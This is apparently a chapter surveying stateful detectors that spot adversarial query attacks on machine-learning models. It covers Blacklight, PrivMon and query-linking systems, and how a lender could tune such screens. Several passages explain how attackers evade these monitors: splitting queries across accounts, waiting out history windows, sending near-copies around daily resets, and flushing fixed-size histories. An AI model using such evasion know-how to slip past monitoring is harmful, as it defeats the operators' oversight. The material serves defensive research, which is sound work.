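Chen and colleagues used the mean rule in what they believed was the first system to detect from a history of queries that someone was making adversarial examples. They kept a separate history for each account and set *k* to 50. An encoder reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to 256 before the system measured distances.

Chen and colleagues trained this encoder on pairs of images, so its loss, unlike an autoencoder's, compares them directly. They first trained a small network to classify images, then replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers and trained it further on two kinds of pair. A similar pair was an image and a slightly altered copy of it, for example one that was a little brighter. A dissimilar pair was two different images. Training minimised a contrastive loss:

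*L* = ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x′*)‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*(*y*) − *e*(*y′*)‖²)

Here *x* and *x′* are the similar pair, *y* and *y′* are the dissimilar pair, and *e* is the encoder. The first term shrinks as the codes of similar images move together. The second penalises dissimilar images whose codes are less than the margin *m* apart. Chen and colleagues set *m*² to 10. Two dissimilar images with codes 2 apart then add 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss, while two with codes 4 apart add nothing, so training does not push them further apart.

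The encoder learns to ignore the kinds of change in its training pairs, but it may not ignore others. A lender could build similar pairs by editing real applications the way someone searching for the cut-off would, making small changes to income and larger ones to liabilities. Chen and colleagues suggested trying the idea in other fields with a suitable encoder, but they tested it only on images.

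Their test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and a classifier that was 92 percent accurate. They ran two published attacks, NES and the Boundary Attack. NES samples images around the current one to estimate which change would help, while the Boundary Attack moves along the line where the model's answer flips. In each run, the attacker had to make the model assign a chosen wrong class to a picture without changing any colour value by more than 5 percent of its range. The model returned only a class label. With the threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary images, these were the averages:

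| Attack | Queries | Alarms | Most alarms possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | About 6,376 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 288 |

All the attacks eventually succeeded. Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator would cancel the account at each alarm, so they measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would need. Even the attack that needed fewer accounts used 288 to produce one altered picture. That is a serious obstacle if opening an account takes a credit card or a phone number, but it would do little to stop someone who can open accounts for free.

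The last column of the table follows from how the detector handles its history. It can't raise an alarm until it has 50 stored queries to average over, so the 51st query is the first it can flag. It clears the history after each alarm, so the maximum number of alarms is the number of queries divided by 51. Both attacks reached that maximum, apart from rounding in the averages.

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, turned this limit into a measure of performance. If an attack sends *Q* queries and triggers *D* alarms, then

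*D* ≤ ⌊*Q* / (*k* + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *k* = 3 and ten queries, the detector can raise at most two alarms, on the fourth and eighth queries. Multiplying *D*/*Q* by *k* + 1 gives a score from 0 to 1 that allows a fair comparison between detectors with different values of *k*.

Zheng and colleagues tested the same design on adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes somebody else's model do a different job. Here the attacker used classifiers of everyday objects to sort medical images. The detector raised 83 to 97 percent of the possible alarms in the main runs, and 68 to 89 percent when the attacker needed far fewer queries. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who knew of the screen. The detector worked well even though its encoder was only 63 to 64 percent accurate at judging whether two images belonged to the same class. Recognising slight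 variations of one image is probably easier than recognising that two different photographs both show dogs.

A high score means the alarm goes off soon after it becomes possible, but with *k* = 50 that could be too late for a lender. The forty applications from the opening example would end 11 queries before the first possible alarm, and the ten-query search for an income cut-off would end 41 queries before it. To catch either, a lender would need a much smaller *k*, or a count rule with a low threshold.

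Chen and colleagues also compared their encoder with plain Euclidean distance between pixels, in tests where the attacker knew of the screen and disguised the queries. For light disguises, the two detectors' average alarm counts never differed by more than one, because the disguised images were still within the pixel-distance threshold. For heavier disguises, the encoder produced between 97 and 504 alarms per successful attack and pixel distance between 12 and 88. The encoder's counts were 4.4 to 8.1 times as high, compared with the six to eight times stated in the paper. An operator who expects only unsophisticated probing could therefore start without a trained encoder.

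The most successful disguise worked in 76 percent of attempts and triggered 97 alarms on average, about 37 percent of the maximum. The attacker would still have needed roughly 97 accounts.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

Clearing the history makes sense if the operator closes the account and the attacker has no other. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker with many accounts and an operator who rejects each flagged query but leaves the account open. Under those conditions, the detector built by Chen and colleagues can flag at most one in every 51 attack queries, or 1.96 percent. Li and colleagues measured 1.0 to 1.8 percent on CIFAR-10, and between 78 and 100 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the type.

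Clearing the history after each alarm with *k* = 50 would cap the detection rate at 1.96 percent even with a perfect encoder, so the low rate doesn't mean that the encoder failed to recognise similar images. Li and colleagues attributed the clearing to the computation needed to compare each query with a long history, and designed Blacklight to make the comparison with less computation. Blacklight keeps one history for all accounts and retains it after an alarm. It flags a query that matches any one earlier query, which amounts to a count threshold of one.

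Blacklight compares short fingerprints of the images. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it works as follows:

1. Round each colour value to a coarse scale with steps of 50. Very small changes to a picture mostly disappear at this point.
2. Write the 3,072 rounded values in one long row. Take values 1 to 20, then 2 to 21, then 3 to 22 and so on, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. Apply a one-way hash function to each window. This turns the window into a number that looks random and that nobody can practically turn back into the original values. The operator mixes in a secret random value, the salt, so that outsiders can't compute the same hashes.
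4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the picture if it shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

Keeping the 50 highest hashes instead of a fresh random selection makes the fingerprints comparable. Two pictures that share most of their windows also share most of their highest hashes. Changing one rounded colour value alters at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so it replaces about a third of one hash in the fingerprint on average.

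Li and colleagues worked out how the chance of a match falls as two pictures become less alike. If *D* of the *N* = 3,053 hashes differ, the chance is at most

Σ C(*N* − *D*, *i*) · C(*D*, 50 − *i*) / C(*N*, 50), summed from *i* = 26 to 50

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that a random draw of 50 hashes includes more than 25 of the shared ones. It comes to about 99.8 percent if 30 percent of the hashes differ, 44 percent if half differ and 0.1 percent if 70 percent differ. The last figure would still be far too high for unrelated pictures, because each new query is compared with every fingerprint in the history. In a history of 100,000 it would produce about 100 false matches per query. Blacklight works only because unrelated pictures share almost no windows.

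The fingerprints also make searching fast. The operator keeps a table that lists, for each hash, the stored queries that contain it. To check a new picture, the operator looks up its 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears. Li and colleagues found that this took a few milliseconds with 100,000 stored fingerprints, and that the time hardly increased as the history grew.

In tests with five attack methods on four image collections, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent per query. For four of the methods, it flagged 95 to 100 percent of the attack queries and raised its first alarm after two to seven queries. The Boundary Attack was harder to detect, with 62 to 95 percent of queries flagged and a first alarm after 19 to 48 queries. When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

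Li and colleagues also simulated much shorter attacks by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected all the attacks of four types and 89 percent of the Boundary Attacks. With ten left, it detected between 31 and 100 percent, depending on the type of attack. These tests are more relevant to a loan form than the full-length ones, although a real attack designed to need only ten queries might space them differently.

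The fingerprints themselves would transfer poorly to a loan form. A record with thirty fields has only 11 windows of 20 fields, and the ten middle fields are in all of them, so changing the rounded value of any one of those ten would replace the entire fingerprint. Windows of one field would avoid this, but the screen would then just count matching rounded fields, and an income of 1,990 could again fall into a different group from one of 2,000.

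Attacks on image models are also easier to detect because the final picture has to look like the original, so some of the queries must be close together. When Li and colleagues relaxed that requirement and allowed changes four times as large, the detection rate for two of the five attacks fell to 40 percent. A false loan application has to pass whatever checks the lender makes, but it doesn't have to resemble the true one.

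### A moving window over a stream of queries

*PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the mean rule to two attacks on privacy, membership inference and model inversion. Both involve many similar queries. In membership inference, the attacker tests how much the model's answer changes when the input changes slightly, because answers tend to be more stable on training data. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct training data, such as the face of a person the model can recognise, by improving an image bit by bit.

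Ko and colleagues argue that raw pixels are a poor basis for detecting these attacks, because two pictures can look alike to a person and still differ at most pixels. PrivMon instead takes its reduced representation from inside AlexNet, a pretrained image-recognition network. The operator therefore also avoids training an encoder on the protected model's data, which may be confidential.

PrivMon uses locality-sensitive hashing to find the nearest queries quickly. Its hashes tend to stay the same when the input moves slightly, whereas Blacklight's change completely if anything in a window changes. Each PrivMon hash records which side of a random plane through the origin the representation is on. Two representations at an angle of θ degrees to each other are on the same side with probability 1 − θ/180. PrivMon groups queries by their hashes and computes exact distances only within the new query's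 group.

The shortcut skips almost all unrelated queries, but it can also miss near-duplicates. With sixteen planes, two representations 60 degrees apart end up in the same group 0.15 percent of the time. Two that are 5 degrees apart do so 64 percent of the time, so the search misses about a third of these close pairs. These misses matter less when an attack sends thousands of similar queries than when a borrower submits the same form twice.

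PrivMon keeps only the most recent queries, and each new query replaces the oldest. Ko and colleagues recommend a window of 5,000 queries and calculate how many attack queries at least one window must contain. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day and an attack needs 50,000 over 30 days. The attack then makes up one query in 600, or about 8.3 in every 5,000, so at least one window must contain nine or more. An attacker would have to spread the queries over 250 days to keep every window to at most one. If *k* is larger than nine, though, unrelated queries could enter the average and raise it.

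Ko and colleagues found that PrivMon's AUC varied widely by attack. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack query as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing would score 50 percent. PrivMon scored nearly 100 percent on membership inference attacks that search for the decision boundary, 87 to 95 percent on another type of membership inference and 69 to 92 percent on model inversion. At 69 percent, the detector ranks the legitimate query as more suspicious in nearly a third of comparisons, too often for an operator to rely on single flags. Rejecting flagged queries still reduced the attackers' success to about the level of random queries. Ko and colleagues also tested attackers who knew of the system. Against PrivMon with some extensions, these attackers either learned little or needed an impractically long time.

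### Linking queries into groups

A search can move far from its starting point, so its last queries may have few near neighbours among its first. But each query usually resembles one made shortly before it. *Query Provenance Analysis* uses these resemblances to join queries into groups, then scores each group as a whole.

The system links each new query to the most similar earlier one, with a weight equal to the share of hashes they have in common. It skips the link if the similarity is below a minimum, which it sets using a sample of typically 1,000 harmless queries. A group's score is the sum of its link weights. Suppose each of an attacker's queries is only 20 percent similar to the closest earlier one. After 300 queries, the group has 299 links and a score of 59.8, while two almost identical harmless pictures score less than 1. Averaging the weights would instead rank the harmless pair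 higher, at nearly 1 compared with 0.2 for the attack.

The system then uses Grubbs's test, which measures how many standard deviations the largest value is above the mean, to look for groups with unusually high scores. If such a group has more than 15 queries, a neural network makes the final decision from the group's links and shape. Attack queries tend to form a tree, with bursts of queries around one point followed by a step to the next.

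The evaluation compared the system with Blacklight and PIHA, another detector based on image hashes, on six attacks and four image collections. Attack queries made up 1 percent of the stream. The PIHA averages leave out one collection of grey-scale digits, which PIHA wasn't designed for.

| | Blacklight | PIHA | Linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate per attack query | 71% | 77% | 96% |
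| Precision | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| False positive rate per legitimate query | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Average queries before detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| False positive rate per video frame | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% |

The last row comes from a separate test with frames from 100 harmless face videos, where consecutive frames are nearly identical. Matching single pairs flagged between a quarter and a third of them.

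If only 0.1 percent of queries were attacks, as in the first section's loan example, a detection rate of 96 percent and a false positive rate of 0.04 percent would give a precision of about 71 percent. The neural network also had an advantage in this test because it had been trained on sequences from each attack algorithm. Without that advantage, the average false positive rate against one attack rose from zero to 5.29 percent.

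In this comparison, Blacklight flagged only 3 percent of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whereas its designers, Li and colleagues, had measured 94.9 percent. They had run a version of the attack that aims for a chosen wrong class, while this comparison used one that accepts any wrong class. That difference may explain much of the gap, and a detection rate measured on one version of an attack is a poor guide to the rate on another.

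The gap between the systems was largest for attackers who knew of the screen and adapted to it. In the hardest test, these attackers succeeded in 78 percent of attempts against Blacklight, 88 percent against PIHA and 4 percent against linked groups. Their two best attacks against linked groups, both on CIFAR-10, succeeded 20 and 18 percent of the time. The authors explain that these attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, before a group is large enough for the neural network to evaluate. The search for an income cut-off takes about as many queries.

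### Adding the model's answers

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* separates attacks from harmless camera stills by also examining the model's outputs. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's confidence tends to drift during an attack, whereas it should vary without a pattern for camera stills.

In the first phase, the system collects similar queries into a sequence, using window matching much like Blacklight's but with more randomness. Once the sequence has 15 queries, the second phase begins. The system notes the class that the model predicted for the first query and lists the probability it gave that class for every query in the sequence. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether values in a series are related to earlier ones:

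*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) · Σ *r*ⱼ² / (*n* − *j*), summed over *j* = 1, 2, …, *s*

Here *n* is the length of the series, *r*ⱼ is the correlation between the series and itself *j* steps earlier, and *s* is the largest step considered. Suppose the probability falls by the same amount with each of 15 queries. The correlation one step apart is then 0.8, and with *s* = 1 the formula gives *Q* = 15 · 17 · 0.64 / 14 ≈ 11.7. A series without any pattern would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching that value, and the system flags a sequence if this chance is below 2.5 percent.

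The clearest test used 100 sequences of 50 queries in each of four categories, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One category contained attacks, and the three harmless categories contained random pictures, noisy copies of one picture, and successive camera stills. The two-phase system flagged every attack and none of the harmless sequences. Blacklight with its recommended settings also flagged every attack, but it flagged 66 percent of the harmless sequences for CIFAR-10 and 63 percent for ImageNet. When tuned for accuracy, Blacklight flagged no harmless sequences, but it detected only 53 percent of the attacks for CIFAR-10 and 41 percent for ImageNet.

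A second test, which mixed attacks into a longer stream, is harder to interpret. The paper defines both the true and false positive rates as shares of the flagged queries, so the two should add up to 100 percent, but for ImageNet it reports averages of 100 and 6 percent.

The evidence on attackers who knew of the screen is also uncertain. In tests with 20 pictures from each collection, none of them succeeded against the first phase within 50,000 queries. But none succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, even though *Query Provenance Analysis* had reported success rates of 82 and 98 percent there for the same two attacks, adapted in the same way. Its tests allowed 100,000 queries per attack, and the settings probably differed in other ways. If the attackers in the newer test were weaker, their failure against the first phase is weaker evidence of its strength.

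A lender could apply the second phase to the risk scores its model already produces. But while harmless queries show no pattern when they are camera stills, the same may not be true of loan applications. An honest borrower who asks for 10,000 euros, then 11,000, then 12,000, to see how much the bank will lend, would probably produce a steady trend in the scores as well. If the borrower tried enough amounts, both phases could flag the sequence.

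## Choosing the thresholds and the time window

A lender that uses the count rule has to choose a distance threshold, a count threshold and a time window. It can't sensibly choose them separately, because changing one changes how many false alarms the other two produce.

### How often unrelated records match by chance

Some honest applications resemble each other by coincidence. Let *p* be the probability that two unrelated ones fall within the distance threshold, and let *n* be the number of records in the window. A new application then has *np* chance neighbours on average. If every stored record matches it independently with the same small probability, the number of chance neighbours *N* roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events:

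P(*N* = *k*) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / *k*!, where λ = *np*

The probability of a false alarm is the chance that *N* is at least *c*, the count threshold.

Suppose the lender receives 20,000 applications a day, *p* is 1 in 100,000, and the alarm goes off at three near-duplicates. With a one-day window, λ is 0.2. The probability of a false alarm is 1 − e^(−0.2) · (1 + 0.2 + 0.02), or 0.115 percent per application, which is about 23 false alarms a day. With a seven-day window, λ is 1.4, the probability is 16.7 percent, and the lender gets about 3,330 false alarms a day. Making the window seven times as long multiplies the number of false alarms by about 145. Raising the count threshold to seven reduces them to about 12 a day.

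| Window | Expected chance neighbours | False alarms a day, *c* = 3 | False alarms a day, *c* = 7 | False alarms a day, *c* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 | 23 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 7 days | 1.4 | 3,330 | 12 | Almost none |
| 30 days | 6 | 18,760 | 7,870 | 10 |

The distance threshold has an even stronger effect. If the reduced representation has five numbers and records are spread fairly evenly around the new record, *p* grows with the fifth power of the distance threshold. Widening the threshold by 10 percent raises *p* by 61 percent, and the one-day screen with *c* = 3 then produces about 88 false alarms a day instead of 23. Doubling the threshold multiplies *p* by 32, and the same screen then flags about 19,000 of the 20,000 applications.

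A higher count threshold or a smaller distance threshold reduces false alarms, but can also miss an entire attack. In the ten-query search for an income cut-off, all queries after the fifth fall within the same 1,250 euros. With a distance threshold of 1,250 euros and a count threshold of three, the alarm goes off by the eighth query. With a count threshold of seven, it never goes off, because even the last query has at most six near-duplicates. Narrowing the distance threshold to 100 euros leaves the last query with only two near-duplicates, so even a count threshold of three misses the search.

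A longer window helps catch people who spread their queries out. Someone who sends two near-copies a day never triggers the one-day screen with a threshold of three, but on the fourth day triggers the seven-day screen with a threshold of seven. The lender can run both screens at once, which in this example catches both the quick search and the slow one and produces at most 35 false alarms a day in total.

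### Why real applications cluster

The Poisson calculation is too optimistic for real traffic because some applications are much more likely to match than others. Workers at the same factory may share an employer, a pay grade and a neighbourhood. Couples have the same address. Many people ask for round sums, and some leave the default answers on the form.

Suppose that 95 percent of the applications have an average of 0.1 chance neighbours in a one-day window, while the other 5 percent come from crowded groups and have an average of 2.1. The overall average is still 0.2, but the screen with *c* = 3 produces about 353 false alarms a day instead of 23. Nearly all of them come from the crowded groups.

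Raising the count threshold doesn't solve this. An application from a crowded group has 14.7 neighbours on average in a seven-day window, so it will almost always have at least seven. At *c* = 7, the lender would get about 990 false alarms a day, compared with 12 in the uniform case. A threshold high enough to avoid these false alarms would let an attacker outside those groups send many more near-copies without being flagged.

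One alternative is to recognise the harmless groups. *Resilient Identity Crime Detection*, by Phua, Smith-Miles and colleagues, describes a system for detecting credit application fraud. One layer of the system looks for real social relationships between applicants and lowers their suspicion scores when it finds them. It is designed to resist attackers who invent relationships. A lender could similarly require more near-duplicates before raising an alarm about applicants from a known large employer, although an attacker who claimed to work there would benefit too.

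Image services have the same problem. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Blacklight raised many false alarms on face videos, which shows that a threshold that looks safe on unrelated photographs can be useless for a customer who submits video.

### Calibrating on past traffic

The lender therefore needs to measure the false positive rate on its own applications. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Take a period of past traffic and remove any known attacks.
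2. Replay it in the order in which the applications arrived. For each one, count the earlier applications within several candidate distances and windows.
3. For each combination of distance and window, find the lowest count threshold that keeps false alarms at a level the staff can handle.
4. Insert artificial attacks, such as the forty applications with rising incomes, and see which of the remaining combinations detect them soonest.
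5. Check the chosen combination on a later period that played no part in the choice.

The order of the traffic in the second step matters because shuffling spreads out the bursts that cause false alarms in service. Suppose a new factory opens and forty of its workers apply for similar loans on the same day. If the lender replays the traffic in order with a one-day window and a count threshold of three, the screen flags 37 of them. If the lender first shuffles a year's applications over 250 working days, each worker shares a day with an average of 0.16 of the other 39, so the screen will almost never flag any of them.

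Chen and colleagues shuffled their training images, since the images have no arrival times, and set the distance threshold to flag 0.1 percent of them. They acknowledged that a lower rate might be necessary in practice, but noted that some earlier research on detecting adversarial examples had accepted rates of about 5 percent.

They also chose *k*, the number of nearest queries that the detector averages over, with this calibration in mind. A larger *k* allows a wider distance threshold at the same false positive rate, because an ordinary picture rarely has many close neighbours. An attacker must then spread the queries further apart. They settled on *k* = 50 because the threshold rose steeply up to about that point and then levelled off, while a larger *k* would have delayed the first possible alarm and required more computation.

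One weakness they did not discuss is the size of the calibration history. The training set has 50,000 images, so calibration compared each picture with at most that many. They later estimate storage costs for histories of up to 10.8 million queries from one account, which is at least 216 times as many. If those queries were varied, ordinary pictures, the average number within any fixed distance would rise by the same factor. The 50 nearest would then be closer, and the old distance threshold would flag more than 0.1 percent of queries. An operator should calibrate with a history of the size it plans to keep.

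Li and colleagues calibrated Blacklight by choosing how many of the 50 hashes in a fingerprint two pictures must share to count as a match. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.0 percent per query, to one decimal place, at the default threshold of more than 25 hashes. Lowering the threshold to more than 15 raised the rate to 0.74 percent, which would mean 148 false alarms a day at the lender with 20,000 daily applications.

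When attackers could alter pictures four times as much as usual, the looser setting raised the share of Boundary Attacks that Blacklight detected from 40 to 95 percent. The share stayed at 40 percent for HopSkipJump, a faster relative of the Boundary Attack. Each figure comes from only 20 runs.

*Query Provenance Analysis* sets its minimum similarity for linking two queries at the 90th percentile of the similarities within its sample of harmless queries. That sample is small, so an operator may not need a huge archive to find a useful threshold. When the researchers removed the minimum, the average false positive rate in tests against HopSkipJump rose from zero to 1.31 percent per query on three image collections, and detection failed completely on ImageNet.

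Confirming a low false positive rate takes more data. If the screen flags none of 3,000 independent legitimate queries, the operator can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below 0.1 percent, since a screen with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real false alarms cluster, so 3,000 real queries provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones. The operator should also measure the rate on data that wasn't used to set the threshold. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) does this with a detector for language-model services, using one pool of harmless queries to set the threshold and another to measure the false positive rate.

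Operators should measure false alarms per query, session or account, depending on which they will act on when an alarm fires. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a trap for people who copy language models, warns that a per-query rate may understate the risk for heavy honest users, so it also measures false alarms per session, using 500 simulated harmless sessions of 50 queries each. Likewise, a lender that suspends brokers' accounts should measure false alarms per account by replaying all of each account's queries.

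Old traffic may contain unnoticed attacks. If the bank that Berg and colleagues studied had treated all of its loan officers' trials as legitimate, calibration would have set the count threshold too high to catch the gaming. Investigators can reduce this risk by reading a sample of the records with the highest counts before they set the threshold.

### A theorem on detection and false positives

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues looked for a mathematical limit on how well a screen can do at a given false positive rate. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, they consider an attacker who takes a natural image *x* with *d* colour values and adds random noise δ, which is normally distributed in each value with mean zero and standard deviation β. The screen flags the noisy image if its reduced representation is within the distance threshold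 *r* of the original's.

Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that the encoder *e* stretches distances by at least a factor *K*₁ and at most a factor *K*₂:

*K*₁‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*y*)‖ ≤ *K*₂‖*x* − *y*‖ for all images *x* and *y*

Let *A* be the detection rate for the noisy image, *F* the false positive rate and *M* the average distance between two natural images. The theorem states that

*A* ≤ γ(*d*/2, *t*²/2) / Γ(*d*/2), where *t* = (*K*₂/*K*₁) · (*M*/β) · 1/(1 − *F*)

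Here Γ(*s*) is the integral of *u*^(*s*−1) · e^(−*u*) from zero to infinity, and γ(*s*, *z*) is the same integral from zero to *z*. Their ratio in the theorem is the probability that the length of the noise, ‖δ‖, is at most *t* times β.

The proof has four steps:

1. The screen detects the noisy image if ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x* + δ)‖ ≤ *r*. The encoder stretches the noise by at least *K*₁, so detection is possible only if ‖δ‖ ≤ *r*/*K*₁. Therefore *A* ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ *r*/*K*₁).
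2. Two natural images *x* and *y* produce a false positive if ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*y*)‖ ≤ *r*. The encoder stretches their distance by at most *K*₂, so this must happen whenever ‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ *r*/*K*₂. Therefore *F* ≥ P(‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ *r*/*K*₂).
3. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds a value *a* with probability at most its average divided by *a*. Applied to the distance between natural images, it gives 1 − *F* ≤ *M* · *K*₂/*r*. Rearranging gives *r* ≤ *K*₂ · *M*/(1 − *F*), so a low false positive rate limits how wide the distance threshold can be.
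4. Substituting this limit into step 1 gives *A* ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ *t*β). The length of the noise divided by β has a chi distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, and the formula in the theorem is the standard expression for that probability.

The proof is sound, but the result is of little use for choosing a threshold because *F* is the chance that one pair of natural images matches (*p* in the Poisson calculation), not the rate of false alarms against a whole history. With *p* at 1 in 100,000 and 20,000 stored records, about 18 percent of legitimate queries have at least one chance neighbour. By the theorem's definition, the same screen has a false positive rate of 0.001 percent.

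The limit also hardly depends on *F* when *F* is small. Raising *F* from zero to 0.1 percent increases *t* by only 0.1 percent. At the lender, however, a match rate of 0.1 percent per pair would give every application an average of 20 chance neighbours a day, and a screen with a count threshold of three would flag practically everyone.

The limit is loose. Suppose that records have thirty fields, each running from 0 to 1, that unrelated records are 2.2 apart on average, and that *K*₁ and *K*₂ are equal. To bring the limit down to 50 percent, the attacker would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.41 to every field, and that much noise would leave little of the original record. Even then, increasing *F* from zero to 0.1 percent raises the limit only from 50 to about 50.3 percent. With noise of 0.1 per field, the limit is practically 100 percent for both values of *F*.

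Real attacks on images use far less noise than the theorem would require. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet pictures. If the noise is about as large as the distance between consecutive attack queries, the theorem allows a detection rate of practically 100 percent with no false positives.

The theorem also requires *K*₁ to be greater than zero, so different inputs must have different codes. A continuous encoder that reduces its input to fewer numbers can't achieve this for all possible inputs, which makes *K*₁ zero, and the theorem then sets no limit.

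There is a trade-off because widening the distance threshold can only add matches, for attackers and honest users alike. Hooda and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on Blacklight and PIHA with random samples of a million pictures from each of two collections, though they extrapolated one set of results from 100,000. A higher detection rate always came with a higher false positive rate, and the trade-off got worse for the operator as the attacker added more noise.

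More noise also hurt the attacker in these experiments, because it made the attacker's estimate of how to change the picture less accurate. The threshold therefore only has to catch queries close enough together to be useful to the attacker. An operator can find out how close that is only by testing with simulated attacks.

### Limiting the history by time or by number

A history can cover a fixed period or a fixed number of queries. Fraud detection systems use both. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) describes one method for credit card accounts that compares behaviour over thirteen weeks and another that uses a moving window of 24 transactions. Phua, Gayler and colleagues (2017) match each new credit application with every earlier one inside a window. At 20,000 applications a day, this takes about 400 million comparisons a day for a one-day window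 and 2.8 billion for a seven-day window.

With a fixed period, the number of stored records rises and falls with traffic. Suppose applications at the lender double to 40,000 a day before Christmas. In a one-day window, λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4. False alarms at *c* = 3 rise from 23 to about 317 a day, because there are twice as many applications and each one is about seven times as likely to have three chance neighbours.

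A history of the last 20,000 applications would keep λ at 0.2, so false alarms would only double, to 46. But it would cover just half a day, and slow attackers are harder to detect in a short history. PrivMon's recommended window of 5,000 queries would cover about seven minutes at a service that receives a million queries a day.

Seasons also change how similar the applications are. If many students borrow small sums in September, *p* rises even if total traffic doesn't. The lender can include the same season of an earlier year in its calibration data, or track the distribution of counts each week and adjust the thresholds. If the adjustment is automatic, an attacker could push the count threshold up by adding near-copies gradually, so the lender could limit how far the threshold moves without a person's approval.

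Whether the query history is limited by time or by number of queries makes a large difference to an attacker who waits for old queries to disappear. Chen and colleagues estimated this difference for their most successful attack, which triggered 97 alarms on average. They assumed the attacker had one account and somehow knew which query would set off the next alarm, so could stop just before it and continue once the history was empty.

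With a time limit of 100 hours, the attacker would have to wait 97 times, or 9,700 hours, which is more than a year for one altered picture. Storage would cost the operator little. Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute at the time, so one account could send at most 10.8 million in 100 hours. Each query is stored as 256 two-byte numbers, so the full history would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost about $0.14 a month.

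If the history holds at most 10,000 queries, the attacker could empty it by sending 10,000 random pictures. Doing this 97 times would take about 970,000 queries and cost around $1,500 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand, compared with about $20 for the same attack without a screen. The cost of storing 10,000 queries is negligible. Chen and colleagues put it at $0.0007 a month, although the storage price they quote gives about $0.00013.

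At 1,800 queries a minute, an attacker can send 970,000 queries in about nine hours. The time limit therefore delays the attacker by a year, while the query limit delays them by only a working day and costs them $1,500. If queries are free, as quotes from an online lender usually are, only the short delay remains. A time limit is the safer choice for a lender, provided it can store the queries from its busiest period.

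A time limit offers much less protection for a short form. Suppose an applicant needs six closely spaced queries to find the income cut-off, and the lender uses a seven-day window with a count threshold of three. The applicant can send three queries, wait a week and send the other three without triggering an alarm. If each account has its own history, an attacker can also shorten the wait by splitting the queries among several accounts. Ten accounts would reduce the 9,700 hours to about six weeks.

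Some systems clear the whole query history at regular intervals instead of removing each query as it ages. *Blacklight* suggests doing this every day or two, and *Query Provenance Analysis* does it every 24 hours. A reset is simple, but an attacker who knows it happens at midnight can send three near-copies of a loan application a minute before and three more a minute after. If the alarm triggers only on counts above a threshold of three, neither group triggers it, whereas a moving window would catch the fourth copy.

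Li and colleagues tested an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset. The fastest attack on CIFAR-10 needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years with one reset a day, and the slowest needed 65,837. The delay is so long because Blacklight flags a query that matches even one earlier query, so the fastest attack sent only about one query per reset (1,125 in all). With a count threshold of three, an attacker could send up to three near-copies between resets, which might cut the delay to about a third.

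An operator can also keep suspicious queries longer than ordinary ones. Between resets, *Query Provenance Analysis* keeps the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. Together with the daily resets, this made the system 3.8 times as fast. A lender could extend the idea across windows by keeping an application for a month if it already has one or two near-duplicates, and for a week otherwise. The lender would have to recalibrate, since the stored records would no longer be a fair sample of its traffic.

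### One history per account or one for everyone

Chen and colleagues keep a separate history for each account, whereas Li and colleagues pool all queries. Separate histories are smaller, so they produce fewer chance neighbours and allow a wider distance threshold. For example, a lender's pooled history might be 667 times as large as that of a broker who submits 30 applications a day. For the broker's history, *p* could then be 667 times as high with the same expected number of chance neighbours. In a five-number representation, the distance threshold could be about 3.7 times as wide, which makes near-copies much harder to disguise.

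This advantage shrinks if the broker's clients resemble one another. A broker who specialises in nurses at one hospital will submit many similar records, so *p* within that account may be far higher than *p* across all the lender's traffic. The lender should estimate *p* separately for each kind of account.

Separate histories fail when the attacker changes accounts because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the operator doesn't know that the old user and the new one are the same person. With *k* = 50, an account's 51st query is the first that can trigger an alarm, so someone with enough accounts never has to send that many from any of them. Separate histories would also be almost empty for a lender whose customers apply directly, because most people submit only one or two applications.

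A pooled history links queries from different accounts, but it also contains more queries that are close by chance, so it needs a narrower distance threshold. If it holds a fixed number of queries, ordinary customers' queries also push out older ones. At the lender, ordinary traffic replaces a pooled history of 20,000 applications in a day, without any effort from the attacker.

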